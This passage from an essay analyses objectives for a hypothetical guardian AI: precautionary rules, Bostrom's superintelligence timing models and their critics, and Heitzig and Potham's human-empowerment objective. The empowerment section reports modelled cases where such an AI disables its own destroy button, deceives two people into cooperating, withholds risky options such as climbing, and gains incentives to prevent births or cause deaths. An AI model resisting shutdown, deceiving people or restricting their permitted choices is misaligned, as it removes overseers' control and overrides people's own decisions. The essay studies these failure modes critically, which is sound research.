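| Worst estimate in a set | Depends on the ranges and on W | None, but favors the better-understood option | Gardiner's core principle |
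| Limit on risk added to a default | Forbids if the limit is below a 52% rise in odds | Abstaining | Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin |

W is one way to write the extra weight in Sunstein's principle into an AI's objective. The worst-estimate design, like Gardiner's principle, responds to unreliable probabilities. But it lacks his condition about the benefits at stake, so an AI using it could ban a cure that his principle would leave to another rule.

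The limit on added risk comes closest to strong precaution applied only to catastrophe, because an activity must pass a test that the default does not. It is milder than the rule against ruin, which requires near-certainty that a technology is safe. It also permits anything that lowers the risk, without requiring anyone to use it.

No rule in the table corresponds to More's proactionary principle. A designer could add one that has the guardian forbid a technology only if a ban would be better even on the estimate most favorable to the technology. In the example with ranges, that estimate is a 99.9% chance of survival, so the guardian would permit the technology.

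A designer might also build a proactionary guardian by accident, because a limit on added risk depends on what counts as abstaining. If the guardrail applies to people's actions, abstaining means keeping the technology off the market. If it applies to the guardian's own actions, as in Bengio and colleagues' design for an AI's outputs, abstaining means leaving people alone. Suppose enforcing a ban might start a war, and the AI estimates the chance of extinction at 5% with the ban and 3% if the technology is allowed. A strict guardrail on the guardian's own actions would block the ban, and the technology would go ahead.

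## Whose survival counts, and what the alternative is

An AI with the survival bonus described above receives it if humanity survives the century, even though nearly everyone alive today will be dead by then. A designer could instead tie the bonus to the survival of people alive now. These two objectives can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose the technology in the running case would also stop people from aging. If the guardian forbids it, people face an average 2.5% risk of dying each year, and each has about an 8% chance of living through the century. If the guardian permits it, the annual risk falls to about 0.07%, and the chance rises to about 90%, even allowing for the extra risk of extinction. A guardian that gives a bonus for humanity's survival forbids the technology once W is above 96. One that gives the bonus for the survival of living people permits it however large W is. (The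 calculation is illustrative, but the annual risks come from the model described next.)

### Bostrom's case for launching early

Nick Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, has since worked out what follows if only living people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

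In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would permanently lower their risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if each of those years were also twice as good.

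This model compares only launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models let people wait while researchers make the AI safer. The table gives the best delay in four of these models when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| What the model counts | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
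| The same, with life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Even so, the best time to launch in the model comes while the risk of killing everyone is still about 18% in one case and 21% in the other. Very long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but not useless.

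Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In the eight scenarios he models, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of at most 1.3 years after the system exists. Under his maxim "swift to harbor, slow to berth", people who could also control how soon the system exists should often hurry to reach the stage when safety research moves fastest.

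He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and it treats the launch date as a free choice, whereas real attempts to delay AI could backfire. Two of the dangers he lists apply directly to a guardian AI. Enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism, and a temporary pause might never end. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the waiting, but not if a single actor controlled the timing. A guardian AI would be such an actor, and it would not age.

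Medical progress could also make waiting a better alternative to launching. If people expected medicine to slow aging by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most of them would still be alive. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls a glaring omission. That likelihood matters a great deal to a guardian, which could forbid superintelligence and still permit research on aging.

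### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the models measure people's well-being but mostly leave out what they want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent.

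The need for consent is a good reason not to let a laboratory decide alone, though a delay, like any other ban, also affects people who may not have consented to it. A vote would settle who decides, but the voters would still need a way to compare the risks.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a convenient defense. He says readers will take the paper as a case for speed, and Bostrom can then tell critics that he was only exploring one moral perspective. In the online discussion, Bostrom says he would not argue that the perspective is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Exploring a single perspective is normal in philosophy, and the paper states its assumptions early. But as Oliver Habryka points out in the same discussion, the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

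Habryka mainly objects that the perspective itself is indefensible. He argues that earlier generations that followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replies that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but many positions lie between these extremes.

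Another commenter tested that middle ground by rerunning the simplest timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months, and they can expect to live about 1,120 years. The more generous people wait 11 years and can still expect to live about 1,008. The longer delay cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. This seems the most useful of the criticisms, because it keeps Bostrom's model and shows that a modest concern for future people changes the best delay.

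Under the 97% limit, a 97% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter asks whether anyone would accept the certain deaths if the surviving 3% lived for 1,400 years. If not, it is hard to see why the gamble would be better, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answers that the simple model can be used only to find when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

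### Future generations and the waiting rule

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. He later described his paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the reasoning this way. Faster progress might save billions of lives, but a civilization that spread through space could eventually support more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction matters more than speed. For example, if humanity's future could last a billion equally good years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

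The essay argues that this reasoning fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas an AI that killed everyone might build a civilization of its own and spread through space instead. The essay therefore compares only the deaths and benefits among people alive today. Its author would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives and ten points of risk come to 800 million expected deaths. A decade costs about 620 million lives, against 80 million for one point. (These totals assume, generously, that the AI would have prevented every death.)

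This reply adds a third answer to the question of whose survival counts, namely that of intelligent life from Earth, human or not. A guardian with that objective might allow AI to replace humanity, while one built to protect humans would treat replacement as extinction. A guardian's designers would therefore have to define "survival".

A simple rule shows how much the choice between the species and its living members matters. Suppose the group whose survival counts faces a background hazard *h*, a constant annual chance of dying from other causes. Launching a technology carries a one-time risk *p* of killing the group. Safety research reduces *p* at a rate *g*, so that *p* falls by *gp* a year. If the launch succeeds, the group is safe from then on. The chance of reaching safety by launching after *T* years is

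e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. Per year of waiting, the risk of a failed launch falls by *gp*. But there is also a chance of *h*(1 − *p*) that the group dies first when its launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *gp* is greater than *h*(1 − *p*), so the group should launch when

*p* = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If the risk is at or below this level, the group should launch immediately. Bostrom's models approach the same threshold as life after the launch becomes extremely good. In Bostrom's models, any discount rate is added to *h*.

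The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 10% that falls at 5% a year. The species hazard is illustrative, and the individual hazard corresponds to Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life.

| Whose survival | Annual hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of reaching safety, launching now | Chance after waiting 33 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | 0.1% | 2% | 33 years | 90% | 95% |
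| People now alive | 2.5% | 33% | None | 90% | 43% |

Both groups face the same technology and safety research, and both want only to survive. They disagree because individuals die much sooner than species do. A guardian AI that protected the species would delay the technology for 33 years, during which more than half of the people now alive would die.

Living people would also disagree with each other about when to launch. A frail person with a 10% annual risk of dying should accept a launch risk of up to 67%. A healthy 20-year-old with an annual risk of 0.07% should want to wait until the launch risk fell to about 1.4%, or until their own risk of dying had risen enough with age to justify launching. Bostrom makes the same point about the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean launching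 earlier.

The rule makes two drastic simplifications. It counts only the chance of reaching a safe period, so it gives no value to the years before launch. If safety research made no progress, under the rule humanity should launch at any risk short of certain extinction, even though it could otherwise expect to last another thousand years. The rule also assumes that the hazard ends at launch. If launch only halved the hazard, a guardian trying to maximize humanity's expected remaining years should wait about 46 years instead of 33.

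### What comes after survival

How much a guardian should value humanity's survival also depends on whether danger ever ends. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that supporters of work on existential risk often get this wrong. He examines Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That claim concerns the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century alone at 15% to 20%, so even this small reduction in total risk would require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

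Thorstad also argues that preventing one catastrophe achieves less when others are likely to follow. He reworks an estimate of what spending $250 billion to reduce existential biological risks by 1% would achieve. Under one set of assumptions, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. If humanity also faces a 20% total risk of extinction each century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.

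His paper *High risk, low reward* puts the point in a formula. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, the expected future is worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. At a risk of 20% that is four centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999. People who think the world is very dangerous should therefore value its future less, unless they expect the danger to pass. Thorstad calls the idea that it will pass the "time of perils" hypothesis and doubts that it is well supported. The waiting rule assumes a version of this hypothesis, in which a successful launch makes humanity safe.

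The formula also suggests how large the survival bonus in the running case should be. Let W be the value of all the centuries after this one, each worth 1 for as long as humanity lasts. If the risk stays at 2% a century, W is 0.98/0.02, or 49. That is less than the 96 needed for a ban, so the guardian permits the technology. If the risk drops to 0.1% a century after this one, W is 999 and the guardian forbids it. The decision changes when the risk in later centuries is about 1% each. On these illustrative numbers, a guardian that cares about future generations is stricter when it expects them to be safer.

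The result assumes that the technology makes only this century better. If it doubled the value of every later century too, the guardian would permit it at any of these levels of background risk. Growth in the value of future centuries would make the guardian less willing to permit it. Thorstad calculates that if each century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk from 2% to 1.8% is worth 495 times the value of the present century. Without growth, the same cut is worth only a tenth of the present century's value. A guardian that expected humanity to spread rapidly through space would therefore require a bonus much larger than 49.

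### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction, with a value of 0, is the worst outcome in the running case. But some futures in which humanity survives could be worse, such as permanent slavery, as came up in the debate about maxipok. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the commenter cousin_it argues that Bostrom overlooks this possibility. If powerful people aligned superintelligence with their own wishes, they could dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter replies that there would be no economic reason to enslave people once machines did every job better. Cousin_it answers that some people want to dominate others for its own sake.

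Even a modest chance of such an outcome changes Bostrom's simplest calculation. If there is a 10% chance that superintelligence leads to people living 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to 77%.

In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that because the future could be terrible, a sufficiently risk-averse decision rule could favor extinction. Suppose a guardian assigns survival a 70% chance of leading to a wonderful future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40, so a guardian that maximizes expected value prefers it to extinction.

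A risk-averse rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. For example, a rule might start with the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Survival is then worth

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

so the guardian prefers extinction, although a wonderful future is more than twice as likely as a terrible one. Maximin goes further still. It prefers certain extinction if survival carries any chance at all of a future worse than extinction.

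One reply is that the terrible futures may be too unlikely for this to matter. If the chance of a wonderful future were 75% instead of 70%, the same rule would favor survival. But nobody can reliably estimate these chances, and a guardian should not decide whether humanity continues based on a difference of five percentage points.

A stronger reply is that the guardian would be imposing its caution on other people. Someone may reasonably refuse a gamble with their own life, but most people want to go on living even though things might turn out badly. Häggström's demand for consent applies even more strongly here than it does to Bostrom. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas people in a bad future might find a way to improve it, unless whoever made it bad could also make it permanent.

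Many people would sensibly take the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with the rule. A guardian AI that applied the rule literally would not, so its designers would have to notice the problem in advance.

A large survival bonus would prevent the guardian from choosing extinction in this example, but it could also make the guardian keep humanity alive in a future that almost everyone in it wished would end. With W = 98, the guardian would prefer a surviving world worth −90 to extinction, because the bonus brings that world's total to 8. The designers could award the bonus only when the surviving world is worth more than zero, but then they would have to tell the guardian which lives are worse than no life at all.

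## What objectives based on human power would protect

A survival bonus is the same for a prisoner as for a free person. An AI could instead protect people's power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever they might want. Death takes away all of that power, so such an AI would still try to keep people alive, but it would count a permanent coma as about as bad as death.

### Empowerment

Much of the research on this idea builds on empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment* as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person by giving each more options. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Counting the available actions would be a poor measure because two actions may have the same result and one action may have a random result.

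They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from information theory, where it means the most information that a sender can get through a channel. Here the message is the agent's sequence of actions, A, and it arrives as the reading of the agent's sensors a few steps later, S:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information that the reading contains about the actions. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight distinguishable situations has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Someone who ends up in the same situation whatever they do has 0 bits, as does a dead person, who can't act or sense anything.

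*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggests that a robot could protect people by maximizing their empowerment. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, but to obey it, a robot would have to understand "harm," a word whose meaning even lawyers dispute. A robot that maximizes people's empowerment needs no definition of harm and no separate penalty for death, because death removes a person's options and so lowers their empowerment.

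In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to go there, but only when the person is close enough to walk past. It also has a reason not to stand right next to the person, because it would be in the way.

The calculation covered only a few steps ahead. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation, because a robot with a short horizon could stop a bullet but would not account for the benefit of a restriction that helps people later, such as an environmental law. A guardian AI that had to judge a technology's effects over a century would need a much longer horizon.

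Empowerment also leaves out what people might want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an AI maximizing it can prefer to give people great influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, even when it could have let them attain every goal. For example, a dial that selects one of a million patterns of static on a screen provides about 20 bits of empowerment, while a choice between staying ill and getting well provides one.

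Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander could reach several futures until an AI started helping someone else. After that, all of the bystander's actions led to the same future.

### From single goals to everyone's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an objective that covers many people and takes their possible goals into account. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised that objective and derived most of the formulas from axioms.

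The AI takes a long list of goals that a person might have, without trying to work out what the person actually wants, and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. These estimates allow for human error, so an option that people would usually get wrong adds little. The AI then combines the estimates in stages, using the 2026 formulas in the table.

| Quantity | Formula | Effect of larger parameters |
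|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment, C | 1 if the goal already holds, 0 if everything ends without it, otherwise γₕ × the expected C one step later | γₕ (below 1) gives more weight to goals that take a long time |
| One person's power, I | log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals | ζ (above 1) favors goals the person can attain reliably |
| Everyone's present power, P | −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people | ξ gives more protection to the least powerful |
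| Long-term power, L | −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum of γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP) over all times t)^ρ | γᵣ (below 1) gives more weight to the future, η evens out power over time, and ρ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty |
| Chance of choosing an action | Proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power to expect after the action | βᵣ makes the AI choose the best action more consistently |

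Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favor, their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, they have four goals with a 50% chance of attaining each. Their power is then log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. (Both examples ignore delays.)

The formula for P gives the most weight to the people with the least power. If two people have 10 bits each and ξ is 1, P is 9. If the same 20 bits are split 19 and 1, P is only about 1. Heitzig and Potham particularly want to protect a person's last bit, the last choice between two options. They prove that no gain to k other people with one bit each can make up for taking it away, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protection is limited, since with ξ = 1 it holds against the interests of only one other person.

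The last row of the table describes "soft" maximization, in which the AI usually picks the best action but sometimes picks another. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and they worry that an AI that fully maximized it might seriously damage those aspects.

The results depend heavily on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that some goals may come in many more variations than others. If a list had 1,000 shades of wallpaper and one entry for freedom from pain, a wallpaper shop would give someone about 10 bits of power, and a painkiller would then add almost nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that this measure of power is a safe objective by itself. They mention a companion manuscript on how an AI could game the choice of goals.

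A goal also counts as attained if it comes true without the person's help. Suppose someone can influence nothing, but the world is certain to pass through seven more states, each of which fulfills a different goal on their list. By the 2026 formulas, this person has almost 3 bits of power, and a dead person could have as much. Designers could give dead people zero power by listing only goals that people must be alive to attain, plus a single goal for being dead, which is needed because the theory requires every state of the world to fulfill at least one goal. The calculations below assume such a list.

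### Confirmation, self-harm and the off switch

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an AI with this objective would do in several simple situations. In one, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The AI decides in advance how often to ask for confirmation, and starts again if the answers don't match. Obeying at once gives the person a 90% chance of getting what they want. Asking for confirmation once raises this to almost 99% but takes longer. With γₕ = 0.99, the AI would ask once under the 2026 formula. It would have asked twice under the 2025 version, which did not discount the time that the final, successful round takes.

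The AI would also limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. An AI that maximized empowerment as Klyubin defines it would offer as many options as possible.

This concern for human error becomes more troubling when the options are dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals without the pill, but only one, staying alive, in a coma. Having the pill adds a little power because it gives the person one more option. But with γᵣ = 0.99 and ξ and η at 1, the AI hands it over only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per period.

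Few people would object to that decision, but the same reasoning applies to mountain climbing. Suppose climbing adds ten goals to the person's 100 but could leave them in a coma. By the same formula, the AI would allow it only if the risk of a coma was below about one in 100,000 per period. A guardian that valued people's options could therefore take away many that they use and enjoy. It would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality.

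In another example, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. The person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and fewer without it. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing each button per period, the AI nearly always leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a pause interrupts its help but destruction ends it permanently. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1%, the AI leaves both buttons working, provided the person could attain at least about 92 goals without it. It disables both if the person could attain hardly any goals without it.

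Salge and Polani had already conjectured that a robot would protect itself if it maximized human empowerment over a long enough period. The more useful the AI believes it is, the stronger this incentive becomes, and a harmful AI that overestimated its own usefulness would resist destruction too. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume some chance that it will break down or turn against people, which should make it less inclined to let them depend on it. (The next section considers whether people should accept a guardian they cannot remove.)

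The AI might also deceive people. In one example, two people each do best by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. With correct beliefs, one cooperates and has a one-third chance of reaching their goal, while the other defects and is certain to reach theirs. If the AI makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a three-quarters chance. The AI's aversion to inequality makes it prefer the second result, so it misleads them both. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power. They suggest that designers could add a penalty for false beliefs.

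The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small grid with a robot, a simulated human and a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot did not know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that an AI can learn a helpful sequence of actions without knowing what a person wants, but it is very weak evidence about a guardian AI. All five runs used the same map, where helping the human carried no risk of death and could not hurt anyone else. The robot also had no off switch to disable. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings, as well as independent attempts to make it fail.

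### How much risk the AI would accept

The formulas imply a definite level of caution, which is easiest to calculate for one person and one period with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1. Long-term power is then

L = −log₂ E[2^(−I)].

Suppose the person has 10 bits of power for certain, which is equivalent to a free choice among 1,024 goals. A new technology would raise this to 20 bits, or about a million goals, but has a probability *p* of killing them and leaving them with zero. The AI accepts the gamble if

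(1 − *p*) × 2^(−20) + *p* < 2^(−10),

which means that *p* must be below 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. An AI that maximized the expected number of bits would accept any risk up to 50%. The table repeats this illustrative calculation for other prizes.

| Power if the gamble succeeds | Highest risk accepted by Heitzig and Potham's AI | Highest risk accepted by an AI maximizing expected bits |
|---|---|---|
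| 11 bits | 0.049% | 9% |
| 12 bits | 0.073% | 17% |
| 20 bits | 0.098% | 50% |
| 100 bits | 0.098% | 90% |

No benefit, however large, can raise the first limit above 1/1,024. The term 2^(−I) measures how far the person is from unlimited power. At 10 bits it is already close to zero, so the person has little left to gain, while death would raise it to 1. Under a survival bonus, by contrast, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk short of certain extinction.

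The AI also becomes stricter about risk as people become more powerful. With 3 bits secure, it would accept a risk of up to 12.5% for a large enough prize, but with 20 bits secure, it would accept a risk of only about one in a million. A fixed survival bonus makes the AI less strict as the world improves, because the bonus then matters less.

In the running case, suppose each survivor has 10 bits of power if the guardian forbids the technology and 11 if it permits it, which doubles their options. The guardian forbids the technology because it would accept an increase in the chance of extinction from 2% to about 2.05%, but not to 3%. Even unlimited benefits would raise that limit only to about 2.1%.

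Soft maximization makes this verdict less dependable. With βᵣ at 5, the value in the gridworld experiment, the guardian would permit the technology about 13% of the time. An occasional second-best choice does little harm in a gridworld, but a guardian that kept facing the same decision would eventually permit the technology.

This objective resembles catastrophe-only precaution more than any other principle in the earlier sections. It is close to Steel and Bartha's lexical version, in which no benefit can outweigh a higher risk of extinction, but it tolerates a small increase in that risk. Like a survival bonus, it avoids circular preferences, has no default and assigns no burden of proof. It would easily allow a medicine that killed one patient in 10,000 and saved one in 1,000.

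However, the catastrophe it guards against is a person's loss of all power, not human extinction. With the parameters at 1, a 0.04% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 0.04% of people. If eight billion people had 10 bits each, the AI would let as many as 3.9 million of them die to give everyone else one more bit. Setting η or ρ above 1 would make a risk of everyone dying together count as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

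These parameters can greatly change how cautious the AI is. For the 20-bit prize, raising ρ from 1 to 2 would cut the acceptable risk from 0.1% to about 0.0001%, and lowering ρ to 0.1 would raise the acceptable risk to 33%. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that ρ be above zero once the AI is averse to uncertainty, so the designers would have to choose how much risk people should run.

### When the number of people can change

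Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people, but they acknowledge that large applications are likely to raise problems of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A guardian AI would face these problems immediately, because its decisions would affect who is born and how long people live.

With ξ = 1, everyone's present power is

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−I) over all people).

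Each person with finite power adds a positive amount to the sum and so lowers P. If one person has 10 bits, P is 10. If a second person with 10 bits is born, P falls to 9, although nobody has lost any power. A newborn with no power would bring P down to about zero. Under the axioms, only the arrival of an "all powerful" person leaves P unchanged. A guardian that updated its list of people as the population changed would therefore have a reason to prevent births.

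The AI would also have an incentive to bring about people's deaths if it removed the dead from the list. Removing the person with the least power would raise P the most, and P would reach its highest defined value when only one person was left. With nobody left, the sum would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. If a programmer handled that case by treating P as infinite, extinction would be the best possible outcome.

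The calculations above keep the dead on the list at zero bits, which removes this incentive. But a list fixed when the guardian started work would leave out everyone born later, so the guardian would have no reason to protect them for their own sake. The designers could instead list everyone who might ever live and give each person zero bits until birth. Each birth would then raise P, so the guardian would have a reason to create as many people as it could.

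Designers could instead divide the sum by the number of people alive. Adding a person whose 2^(−I) equals the existing average would then leave P unchanged. However, the death of anyone with below-average power would raise P, and an empty world would still have no defined value. Designers could give extinction a very low value by hand, but the objective was supposed to make such a survival bonus unnecessary.

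## What each rule would forbid at the scale of a civilization

In the running case, the guardian knows the odds of survival under each option. With real technologies, specialists may be unable to estimate the odds, or may think every option could lead to catastrophe. The five cases below have these difficulties, and the rules handle them differently.

Catastrophe-only precaution here means Stephen Gardiner's version, which applies only if the catastrophe is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, people give up little by avoiding it, and the precaution ensures that they avoid it. The survival-weighted objective has a bonus W of one million. The other three rules are strong precaution, Max More's proactionary principle, and plain expected value, which counts only the worth of this century's world. Adding the worth of all future generations to plain expected value would bring its results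 closer to those of the survival-weighted objective. The worths assigned to each technology and the calculations based on them are illustrative.

### Particle colliders

Physicists use machines such as the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Apart from the black hole mentioned earlier, critics have suggested two ways this could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might knock empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

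The usual argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. In 1999, physicists used this argument to estimate that the chance of RHIC producing a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion per year of operation. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Observers can only exist on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

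Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a more general lesson. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

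Flaws at this rate are plausible. The RHIC strangelet analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model neglected the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7.

In their 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano guarded against such errors with three layers of argument. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would have made equally dangerous black holes on Earth long ago. If it lost its charge too, either it would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.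 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists have published no odds of a black-hole disaster, but that Mangano once mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is meaningful only if the argument behind it is almost certain to be right.

Ord and colleagues admire the layered argument but don't think it settles the matter. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they call it overly bold to assume this without further argument. Their view seems too pessimistic, because a flaw in the argument does not create a black hole, and under standard gravity the LHC has far too little energy to make one.

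Suppose a collider's discoveries would raise the value of the world from 1 to 1.00001, and the chance of disaster, allowing for a possible flaw in the safety argument, is one in 10 million. An AI that maximizes expected value would permit the collider, because it accepts a risk of up to about one in 100,000. A survival-weighted AI with a bonus of one million would forbid it, because its limit is about one in 100 billion. If that AI took Mangano's figure at face value, it would permit the collider.

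More's principle permits the collider because the harm has no significant probability. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply because the disaster is not realistic, so it doesn't forbid the collider either. Strong precaution permits the collider only if the safety review counts as proof of safety. It would count by the standard regulators use for chemicals, but someone could reasonably demand more when the whole planet is at stake.

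Ord and colleagues argue that worrying about flawed arguments would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They reason that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. For colliders, critics have at least described a mechanism, and it adds risk only if the collider runs.

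### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread largely unchecked through people, animals, plants and soil.

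The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose a catastrophic danger. This is strong precaution in form, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make the organism. But the scientists based it on the risk of catastrophic harm, and they did not want to stop all work on mirror molecules.

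Glickstein (2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Since the warning about mirror life, some scientists have pushed to ban or heavily restrict the research (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Ireland (2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone agrees with the warning. Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think.

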